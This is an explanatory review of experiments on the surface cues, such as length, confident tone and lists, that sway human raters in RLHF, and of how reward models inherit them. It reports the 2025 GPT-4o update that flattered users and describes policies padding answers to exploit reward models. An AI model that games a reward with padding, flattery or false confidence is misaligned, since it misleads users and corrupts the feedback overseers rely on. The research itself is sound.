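# Counterfactual tests of the surface cues that human raters reward in AI answers

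## How ratings become a training signal, and why surface cues need experiments

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's opinions of their answers. Raters, who may be paid or may be users who vote, score answers or pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then use many thousands of these judgments to train the model to give the kind of answer raters prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works as intended only if raters judge answers for good reasons, such as accuracy or usefulness. But they may also respond to surface cues, which are features such as length, tone, layout and warmth that a writer can change without changing whether the answer is correct. If they do, the model learns to produce those cues. Researchers test for this by writing two versions of an answer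 that differ in a single cue and seeing which one raters prefer.

### From a choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. This makes it good at continuing documents but rather poor at doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers that models had produced to the same prompt. Each ranking contained between six pairwise choices (for four answers) and 36 (for nine). A collection of such choices, each stored with its prompt and two answers, is called preference data.

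The OpenAI team next trained a reward model on this data. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training raises that number for answers that raters preferred and lowers it for answers they rejected. In the final stage, the language model itself, now called the policy, wrote answers to new prompts. The reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, because unrestricted training can lead to answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. Raters preferred the results by a wide margin. They liked the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters better than those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

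In that final stage, the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters, so the policy also learns whatever the reward model wrongly picked up from their choices.

Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists several ways developers collect raters' choices: graded scales running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and side-by-side votes on public sites such as Arena. Developers often reduce the graded ratings to a win or loss before training. Lambert also warns that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives, so when both answers in a pair are wrong, one still wins.

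According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference judgements and rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks where no program can check the answer. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the preference data, a method called direct preference optimisation. This removes one possible source of error, but the method still relies on the same human choices, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) makes clear.

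In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The update also changed several other things, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

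### The Bradley-Terry formula

Choices are wins and losses, and a reward model has to produce scores. The usual bridge between them is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the sigmoid of the gap is 1 / 1.37, or about 0.73. This means the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a rater chose B, training on that record moves the two scores closer together.

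*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. So a score means nothing by itself, and a claim that a reward model "rewards length" has to be about how the score changes when the length does.

The formula also allows for disagreement among raters, which is common. The contractors who supplied the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters.

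The formula leaves out the raters' reasons. Each record in the preference data shows only which answer won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as one cause of the problem, because the reward model has to infer what raters cared about from patterns across many pairs, and it tends to learn surface patterns.

### Why correlation misleads

Imagine 100 pairs of answers. Each pair has a longer and a shorter answer, and exactly one is correct. The longer answer is correct in 60 pairs and the shorter in the other 40. The raters care only about correctness and never make a mistake.

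Suppose raters always choose the correct answer, and the longer answer is correct in 60 of 100 pairs. Comparing their votes with word counts will show a 60% preference for length, even though length doesn't affect their choices. If a reward model can measure length but not correctness, the best Bradley-Terry fit to these votes gives the longer answer a lead of about 0.41 points, since sigmoid(0.41) is about 0.60. A policy trained against this reward model can then raise its score by padding its answers, which the raters never rewarded.

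In this toy case, we can fix the problem by sorting the pairs by which answer is correct, after which length no longer predicts the votes. But real answers differ in accuracy, completeness, relevance, spelling and much else at once, and nobody records all of it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer contained a list, that answer had won 65.5% of the time. The votes are consistent with people liking lists, but they could also be explained by the better answers happening to contain lists.

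Some comparisons are also hard to find in ordinary data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that a complete answer usually takes some space, so few answers are both complete and short, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two qualities. They measured the harm this does to reward models in a simulation using UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose answers are scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They computed artificial preferences from a fixed formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on samples in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees.

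The two qualities in this simulation had a correlation of 0.6 in the training sample (0.63 in the full dataset). The reward model judged 67.8% of new pairs correctly when they had the same correlation, but 59.7% when the correlation was reversed. The training correlation explains only part of this drop, because the accuracy of a model trained with no correlation also fell, from 69.3% to 64.5%. The drop grew from about 5 points with no training correlation to 8 at a correlation of 0.6 and almost 10 at 0.9. Neither quality is a surface cue, but a reward model that confuses two real virtues when they are correlated can presumably also confuse a virtue with a cue.

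Kobalczyk and van der Schaar raise the further difficulty that on many services the person who votes also wrote the prompt. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and may well like them that way. Jargon would then do well in the pooled votes, and a reward model trained on them could favour it even for people who find it impenetrable. They argue for collecting data differently, by deliberately intervening on the features of answers, because even better analysis of existing votes has limits.

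### Making two versions of one answer

A counterfactual pair is two versions of an answer meant to differ in only one attribute. For example, an experimenter could pad a correct answer to twice its length without adding or removing a claim. Raters who care only about correctness would have no reason to prefer either version, so they should split about evenly. If 60% choose the padded version, the padding caused the imbalance.

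The same logic works for a reward model, with scores in place of votes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of an attribute as its average treatment effect, the mean change in the score when that attribute is switched and everything else stays fixed. The paper contrasts this with comparing the average scores of, say, all the cheerful answers and all the gloomy ones in a dataset. If the gloomy answers also contain more typos, that comparison can show a large effect of mood even when the reward model ignores mood and only penalizes typos.

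The words "meant to" in the definition matter, because text resists being changed in just one respect. Experimenters have three ways of trying.

Researchers can regenerate the answer by giving a model the same prompt again under a different instruction. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) did this with instructions hidden from the raters. One told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. The risk is that a new instruction can change the answer's content as well as its wording. Under the cautious instruction, refusals to answer rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong.

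Experimenters can also plant a known flaw in an answer, so that correctness and a surface cue favor different answers. For instance, they might offer raters a long answer with mistakes and a short one without. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers containing factual or grammatical errors, then edited them by hand because GPT-4 sometimes left the errors out. This method can accidentally change the content around the flaw. One answer with "major errors", on coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and an invented art called Floga, a cross between flute-playing and yoga. A rater might reject that answer because it is silly, without checking any facts.

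Researchers can also have a model rewrite an existing answer, changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs this way, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list or into medical jargon. This method stays closest to the original text, but the model may also tidy up things it wasn't asked to change. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction, and they devised a way to adjust for these unintended changes that involves rewriting the text a second time.

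### Three claims, and what each one needs

People often say that human feedback is "biased" towards length or confidence. This can mean at least three things, and an experiment that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

It can mean that raters like the cue and, given two equally correct versions of an answer, choose the one with more of it. Raters' votes on counterfactual pairs are enough to test this.

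A surface cue can raise an answer's ratings by causing raters to miss errors. For example, they might overlook a false statement in a confident answer that they would have caught in a hesitant one. Votes cannot show whether this happened. To find out, the experimenter has to ask raters to mark the errors they see and compare their marks with an independent count. Hosking and colleagues made that count themselves by checking 300 examples for each type of error.

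Or it can mean that reward models exaggerate the cue, favouring the version with more of it more often than people do. Testing this requires judgements from both people and the model on the same pairs. A preference found only in the reward model isn't evidence about raters' tastes, since the toy case shows that a model can learn to score longer answers higher even when the people who rated them had no preference for length.

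In practice, too, one of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a rater can enjoy a confident answer and still catch every mistake in it. The remedies also differ. Raters who overlook errors may need more time or expertise, while a reward model that exaggerates raters' preferences may need different training data, such as added counterfactual pairs, rather than new raters.

If raters simply like a cue, their preference may need no correction, because the cue can be useful. Numbered steps are easier for a cook to follow than a paragraph, and a hesitant tone is informative when the facts are uncertain. Wu and Aji found that all their judges leaned towards longer answers, but thought this unsurprising because "level of detail" was one of the criteria they had asked for. The right amount of a cue also depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that a summary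 should be more concise than a piece of creative writing.

For this reason, Bharadwaj and colleagues expect a reward model to favor a cue as often as people do, rather than to ignore it. If people choose the version with a list in 70 pairs out of 100, a good reward model should also choose it about 70 times. Choosing it 95 times would exaggerate the human preference, and choosing it 50 times would ignore something that readers value. This standard is sensible for matters of taste but poor wherever the cue has kept raters from noticing an error, because a reward model that matches them perfectly will have learned their mistake.

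## Answers with planted errors: long and wrong against short and right

If length can keep raters from noticing errors, a longer answer should sometimes win even if it contains planted mistakes. Wu and Aji tested this with deliberately wrong answers. The abstract of the final version of their paper, published in January 2025, reports that raters favored answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or ungrammatical. This describes the crowd workers, who supplied nearly all the ratings. A few experts judged some of the same pairs and preferred a short correct answer to a long one with serious mistakes.

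### Twelve ways to answer a question

Wu and Aji chose 40 questions and had GPT-4 answer each one in 12 ways, then edited the results by hand. Six of the answers were about 100 words long and six were about 50. Each set of six included one correct answer, one with a single minor factual error, one with several minor errors and one with several major errors. The other two imitated English learners, one advanced, who makes two or three small mistakes, and one intermediate, who makes at least five serious ones. The factual errors included invented names, wrong numbers and bad advice.

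Twelve kinds of answer form 66 pairs. Showing each pair in both orders for all 40 questions makes 5,280 comparisons. The 377 crowd workers judged them all, about 14 each, and 20 experts judged 200 of them, ten each. Raters could pick either answer or call the two equal.

### Reading the Elo ratings

Wu and Aji summarized the votes as Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for ranking chess players. Every kind of answer starts at 1000. After each comparison the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more if its rating was the lower of the two. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Because points only change hands, the average stays at 1000. The gap between two ratings gives a probability:

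P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, with 174 Elo points equal to one point of reward-model score.

Long answers with several major errors got a rating of 1025 from the crowd workers' votes, and short correct answers got 970. With that 55-point gap, the long, wrong answer should win about 58% of the time. The ratings from the experts' votes were 892 for the long, wrong answers and 1029 for the short, correct ones, so the long, wrong answer should win only about 31% of the time.

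These percentages count each tie as half a win, so they are not quite shares of the vote. If half of all comparisons ended in a tie, for example, 58% would mean 33 wins, 17 losses and 50 ties in every hundred, a preference of nearly two to one among the raters who had one.

### How solid is the reversal?

The experts' ratings rest on little data. If their 200 comparisons were spread evenly, each kind of answer appeared in about 33 of them. By a rough calculation, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of the gap between two kinds is about 85 Elo points, and the experts' gap of 137 is only 1.6 times that. For the crowd workers, with 880 appearances per kind, the standard error is about 17 points, and their gap of 55 is more than three times that. The two groups' gaps differ by 192 points, or about 2.2 standard errors. The groups therefore probably disagree, but it is quite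 uncertain how strongly experts prefer the short, correct answer.

Both groups also responded to the order of the answers. Showing every pair in both orders cancels this effect on average, but it also hides real preferences. Someone who always picks the first answer gives each answer one win, which narrows the gap between the ratings. Someone who clicks at random also narrows it.

Crowd workers and experts agreed on individual pairs barely more often than chance would predict. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.08. If chance alone would make two raters agree 40% of the time, a kappa of 0.08 means that they agreed about 45% of the time. Figures like this depend heavily on how ties are treated. Wu and Aji kept them. In another 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues reported about 80% agreement between crowd workers and LLM judges (language models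 prompted to say which of two answers is better) after dropping ties and inconsistent votes. Agreement was about 60% when those votes were included.

But carelessness can't fully explain the result. Random votes would leave no gap between the long, wrong answers and the short, correct ones, and the crowd workers favored the wrong ones. They were responding to something about the longer answers, and not much to the errors.

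Crowd workers have also compared badly with other raters on different tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 of them label texts from published papers, and they agreed with the human coders less often than language models did. Some of their disagreement was reasonable, since they split more on texts that were ambiguous for everyone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at conversations with replies that experts considered dismissive. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding, while no two experts ever split this way. That figure is somewhat unfair to the crowd, because a single dissenter counts and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

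Asking crowd workers whether they are experts may not help find more accurate ones. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Native speakers recruited online who claimed expertise in English got 68.5% right, and those who didn't got 69.0%. Local students, for whom English was a second language, got 80.8%. The paper suggests that the recruitment site's wording may not have made clear that "expertise" meant training in linguistics.

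### Asking about accuracy alone

An overall vote for a long answer full of mistakes doesn't show whether the rater missed the mistakes or forgave them. Wu and Aji also had raters compare answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. The table gives the Elo ratings for the two kinds of answer discussed above.

| Raters and question | Long, several major errors | Short, correct | Chance that the long answer wins |
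|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, overall | 1025 | 970 | 58% |
| Crowd workers, accuracy | about 1030 | 963 | 60% |
| Crowd workers, helpfulness | 1037 | 983 | 58% |
| Experts, overall | 892 | 1029 | 31% |
| Experts, accuracy | 963 | 1040 | 39% |
| Experts, helpfulness | 1015 | 979 | 55% |

The crowd workers gave nearly the same verdict whatever they were asked to judge. Even when asked which answer was more accurate, they leaned towards the one with several major errors. If they had noticed the errors and forgiven them, they should still have called the other answer more accurate, so it is more likely that they missed them.

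The experts' preference did depend on which question they were asked. They rated the short answer as more accurate but the long one as slightly more helpful. The 36-point lead in helpfulness is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that even a rater who checks facts may reward a wrong answer if asked only which one is more helpful.

Grammar mistakes are useful here because readers can spot them without outside knowledge. The experts' ratings of language imply that a long correct answer would beat a long answer in an intermediate learner's English, with five or more serious mistakes, only 66% of the time. The figure is 56% for crowd workers and 99% for GPT-4 as a judge. The human raters therefore missed at least some mistakes they could have spotted from the text alone, which suggests that they skimmed as well as lacked knowledge.

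Wu and Aji conclude that separate scoring improved GPT-4's judgments of accuracy but did little for the crowd's. The comparison wasn't quite even, because GPT-4 answered a separate query for each of the three qualities, whereas people scored all three on one screen. When GPT-4 had to score all three at once, it wrongly rated long answers with one minor error (1221) as more accurate than short correct ones (1146). With separate queries, it rated the short correct answers higher (1158, against 1120 for the long ones). Crowd workers might also have done better with one question at a time.

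### Length or information?

GPT-4 wrote the short answers in this experiment from scratch with half as many words as the long ones, so they usually had room for fewer facts and suggestions. A rater who prefers 100 words on coping with stress to 50 may want more ideas. Length therefore isn't a pure surface cue here, and the headline comparison sets accuracy against both length and the amount of information. The instructions also named level of detail as a criterion, and the experts, if anything, followed them more closely than the crowd workers did. The experts' helpfulness ratings imply that a long correct answer would beat a short correct one 79% of the time, against 59% for crowd workers.

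Both groups also rated long correct answers as more *accurate* than short correct ones, though neither kind contained planted errors. The margins imply that the long answers would win 69% of comparisons among experts and 63% among crowd workers. Raters may have counted completeness as part of accuracy, or the fuller answers may have just looked better researched. A padded version of the short answer could have helped distinguish these explanations, but Wu and Aji did not include one.

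Comparisons between answers of the same length are easier to interpret. Among the short answers, crowd workers gave correct ones an accuracy rating of 963 and ones with several major errors 955, so the correct answer should win 51% of the time, which is close to chance. The experts gave them 1040 and 787, which raises the expected win rate to 81%. The study's cleanest result is probably that crowd workers could barely tell a correct answer from a badly wrong one, even with no difference in length to distract them.

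These results come from answers that GPT-4 wrote to 40 questions in 2023. The "long" answers were 100 words, which is short for a chatbot now. Current models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are probably harder to spot than invented hobbies and names, so raters would likely miss more of them. However, raters today may also have an AI system to help them check answers, which would help them catch more mistakes.

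### Planted errors since 2023

Later researchers have mostly planted errors in answers that people see one at a time. Their experiments support the finding that people miss a lot of errors, but don't compare a long, wrong answer with a short, correct one. The evidence for that comparison still comes from Wu and Aji.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had GPT-3.5 answer each of 54 general-knowledge questions three times, once correctly, once with minor fabrications and once with major ones. In one example, the word "white" became "pale violet hue" in the minor version and "a brilliant shade of neon green" in the major one. Each of 419 people recruited online rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching the error, they caught 28.6% of the minor fabrications and 52.9% of the major ones.

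Nahar and colleagues point out that someone choosing at random among the five ratings would catch 40%. People caught less than that, but the comparison understates their ability, because most people lean towards believing an answer and so give few low ratings to anything. Their average ratings were 3.99 for correct answers, 3.21 for minor fabrications and 2.43 for major ones, so they could tell the three apart to some extent.

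Before rating accuracy, the participants could also click "like" or "dislike", much as ChatGPT users can. They liked 71% of the correct answers, 52% of those with minor fabrications and 34% of those with major ones. Training on these clicks would reward accuracy on average, but would also give positive feedback to about half of the subtly wrong answers. Half of the participants saw a warning that answers might be inaccurate. The warning raised the share of errors caught by about 6 percentage points for minor fabrications and 9 for major ones, but had no significant effect on likes.

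Other studies have found general warnings even less effective, according to a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They also point out that nearly all the experiments they reviewed measure whether people relied on a wrong answer, while few measure whether people doubted it or checked it. One of these experiments, by Kim and colleagues, is about the closest recent work comes to testing length. Adding an explanation to an answer made people rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong, while adding sources made them rely less on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

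People's working habits seem to matter too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people an assistant that made planted errors and defended them when challenged. Its summary of a science article contained 11 errors, and its advice for a trip to Copenhagen contained 20. Participants who pasted in whole paragraphs tended to leave more of the errors in their finished work, while those who read the task carefully at the start tended to leave fewer. These are correlations, so general carefulness may explain both the habits and the number of errors left.

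Prompting people to check AI output has had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts on people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. People prompted about the plan's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those asked what-if questions accepted the most, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt.

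In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) made an AI tool for drawing diagrams fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Their 577 participants used the tool less as they saw more errors.

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2024 experiment with web searches added, using 560 people and answers by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Participants without any help rated correct answers 3.98 for accuracy on average, almost the same as in 2024. But they rated minor fabrications 3.66 and major ones 3.01, while the 2024 group that saw no warning rated them 3.29 and 2.56. The newer models may have written more convincing falsehoods, although the prompts and participants had also changed.

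Other participants saw Google results next to each answer or ran a search themselves. The results included the correct answer about nine times in ten. Both groups rated the fabrications lower, at about 3.4 for minor ones and 2.6 for major ones. They also rated the model lower overall, at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 from participants without search results. The answers were the same in every group, so a developer who looked only at the overall ratings would conclude that the search results had made the product worse.

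## Confident and hesitant answers: how tone changes which errors raters notice

Wu and Aji's crowd workers missed errors in both short and long answers. Tone may affect which errors people miss. Hosking and colleagues had language models write hesitant and assertive answers, then asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers marked more factual errors in the hesitant answers, although the researchers themselves found more in the assertive ones. But the answers differed in more than tone. A later experiment changed only a few words and found an effect in the same direction.

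### What an overall score picks up

Hosking and colleagues first wanted to know which faults lower an answer's overall score. They collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most of them by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error:

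- factual mistakes
- misreporting of material in the prompt, which the paper calls inconsistency
- self-contradiction
- irrelevance
- wrong format or length
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- bad grammar or spelling
- harmful content
- posing as a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't do

They then used a Lasso regression to predict the scores from the errors:

predicted score = base score − sum of the weights of the errors present

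Lasso fits weights to predict well while penalizing their total size, which reduces weak weights to zero. Six of the ten kinds of error kept a nonzero weight. Refusals had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones.

The four kinds of error with no weight each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the study can't show whether raters mind them. Rarity doesn't explain the low weight on factual errors, though, because workers marked those in about 6% of texts and refusals in only about 2%.

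Unreliable marks may explain part of this. Workers' agreement with one another was 0.94 on refusals but only 0.64 on factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Refusals are easy to see, whereas finding a false date takes a search. If workers often mark the wrong texts, their marks will predict the scores poorly even if raters care a lot about the truth. Either way, the overall scores give developers little information about accuracy.

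The second group also gave overall scores, after checking for errors. These scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the first group's did. This is partly because raters were being consistent with their own error checks, but it suggests that a developer could get scores that depend more on accuracy by having raters look for errors first.

### Marking facts wrong because the answer is off topic

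To check that workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated these answers below the other one in the pair more than 97% of the time, and correctly marked them as irrelevant. But workers also marked these answers more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though neither fault depends on the prompt and workers had been instructed to judge facts "regardless of what the request said".

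Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a quick impression of each answer and let it influence every other judgment. The workers may have had a better reason for marking factual errors, since a summary of the wrong article looks false to someone who takes it for a summary of the right one, but that wouldn't explain the extra contradictions they marked. If first impressions are the cause, error marks partly measure how much a rater disliked the answer, and raters could mark more errors in a hesitant answer just because its tone makes it less appealing.

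### Hesitant and assertive answers

The second study used 1,500 answers from five models. One fifth came from ordinary prompts. The models wrote the rest under a hidden instruction to sound hesitant, sound assertive, use simple language suitable for a child, or use the complex language of an expert. Crowd workers supplied 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. One group of workers confirmed the instructions had worked, but also found the simple answers less assertive.

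Hosking and colleagues labeled a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that the workers and the researchers each marked as containing a factual error. The last column divides the workers' rate by the researchers' rate. Assuming that the researchers were right and that workers never marked a correct answer as wrong, this ratio is roughly the largest share of the errors that workers could have caught.

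| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by the researchers | Most that workers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The researchers found factual errors in about 25 of every 100 assertive answers. Workers marked errors in about 2, so they missed at least 22 or 23. Of every 100 hesitant answers, the researchers found errors in 12 or 13 and workers marked 7, so workers may have missed as few as 5 or 6. As the answers became more assertive, workers marked fewer errors while the researchers found more. The same was true of inconsistency, which workers marked in 8.5% of hesitant answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6% and 19.3%. Hosking and colleagues conclude that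 people trust assertive answers more and so overlook more of their errors.

Complex language did not have this effect on factual errors. Workers marked about as many in complex answers as in simple ones, and their rate was closer to the researchers' for the complex ones. Complex language may have made repetition harder to notice, since the researchers found it in 15.2% of complex answers and workers in 3.2%. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to test a separate question, whether people like jargon when the content stays the same.

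### How much of the difference is due to tone?

The researchers' error rates are based on few answers. Their percentages imply about 6 errors in 48 hesitant answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference of 12 percentage points with a standard error of roughly 7. The gap between researchers and workers grew from 5 points for hesitant answers to 22 for assertive ones, an increase of a little over two standard errors. Between ordinary and assertive answers it grew from 16 points to 22, an increase of less than one standard error. The study therefore gives some evidence that raters treat hesitant and assertive answers differently, but almost none that they miss more errors in assertive answers than in ordinary ones.

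The content changed too, because each instruction made the model write a new answer. For a prompt about making sloe gin, one model's ordinary answer was a recipe with 500 grams of berries, plus cinnamon, cloves and nutmeg. Its assertive answer used half a cup of berries and some water, with no spices. Its hesitant answer disclaimed any knowledge of sloe gin and described how to make regular gin. A rater could reasonably find an error in one of these answers and not in another.

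Models often refused to answer when instructed to be hesitant, which adds to the problem. Leaving out the refusals makes the other answers easier to compare, but the questions that models still answered may have been easier. Hosking and colleagues report that including the refusals does not change their conclusions much.

The hesitant answers also tended to be shorter, so a worker in a hurry could check more of their claims. Workers were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took them less than three minutes. In that time they had to read a prompt and two answers and check both answers for seven kinds of error.

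The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. They had designed the experiment and could see from the wording which answers were assertive, so they may have checked those more suspiciously.

Even with perfect labels, the percentages would not show which answers the workers marked. Some of the 7% they marked may have been correct answers that sounded doubtful. Workers gave the hesitant answers the lowest quality ratings, and the mismatched answers suggest that people find extra faults in an answer they dislike. So an assertive tone may make people miss errors, or a hesitant tone may make them see errors that aren't there. Either effect would teach a reward model to penalize hesitation.

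The firmest result, which doesn't depend on tone, is that workers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers while the researchers marked them in 20.3%, a gap of about three standard errors. Workers also marked factual errors less often in assertive answers than in hesitant ones. That difference, about two and a half standard errors, is probably real too, but the study can't establish that tone caused it.

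### Assertiveness and quality

Across the answers, ratings of quality correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and at 0.53 with ratings of complexity. Hosking and colleagues note that they can't tell whether assertive answers seem better or better answers seem more assertive. The wording of the question makes it harder to tell, because workers rated "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one whatever its tone.

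Hosking and colleagues also compared models and found that, for a given quality score, Meta's Llama 2 was the most assertive and Cohere's Command 52B the least. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere had trained Command on preference scores by a different method. They offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, but the evidence is quite weak because the two companies also used different base models and data.

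### Changing only a few words

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came much closer to a true counterfactual pair. They showed each of 800 crowd workers one picture of a social situation with a short description, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the conduct was acceptable, and its verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a planted flaw, either a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers then changed the tone by swapping words. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones "definitely" and "without doubt". The versions differed in length by an average of 1.5 tokens, or about a word.

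Workers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. The drop from neutral to confident was statistically significant. Tone hardly changed workers' agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system, which averaged 2.56 out of 7 for hedged texts and 2.70 for the other two. Hosking and colleagues' workers, by contrast, gave hesitant answers lower ratings, perhaps because those answers were less useful as well as less confident.

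The percentages for the three tones seem to include texts with no planted flaw. They average 46%, which is closer to the rate at which workers reported errors across all texts (about 48%, counting the four kinds of reasoning equally) than to the 58% for flawed texts alone. Part of the drop in reported errors could therefore be a drop in false alarms. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the effect was largest for texts with a missing step, where a worker who reported nothing had overlooked a real flaw.

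The verdict affected workers' error reports more than the tone did. When the verdict matched the dataset's label, 4% of workers reported an error in reasoning that was sound, compared with 27% when it didn't match. Workers also caught more of the real contradictions when the verdict didn't match the label, 82% compared with 55%. As with the mismatched answers, people who disliked the result found more faults.

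Replacing people with LLM judges may not remove the preference for confidence. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven language models scored hedged and confident answers to job interview questions. All seven scored the hedged answers lower on average, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. The content wasn't quite constant here either, since the confident answer about Big-O notation (a way of describing how fast an algorithm runs) also mentions why engineers find it useful.

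### Does confidence go with accuracy?

It makes sense to trust confident answers more if they are right more often. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested whether they are by having models answer exam questions in five languages and say how sure they were. GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of its most strongly worded answers, which were only slightly more accurate than its other answers. Two Llama models were no more accurate when they sounded sure.

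Rathi and colleagues then gave bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose, from tone alone, whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time and on plain ones such as "The answer is..." even more often, so a model doesn't need to sound emphatic to be believed. Japanese-English bilinguals relied more on hedged answers in Japanese, where hedging is more common, than in English. A hedge that makes English speakers check an answer may therefore prompt less checking when translated.

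In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the tone and length of models' explanations for their answers to exam and trivia questions. Each explanation sounded sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and was written at one of three lengths. The longest explanations by GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words. The shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". In total, 179 people estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

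Participants' estimates of how likely an answer was to be right rose with the confidence of the wording and the length of the explanation. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Long explanations scored 0.54 and the versions with no reasons scored 0.57, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained information about correctness that the explanations didn't convey.

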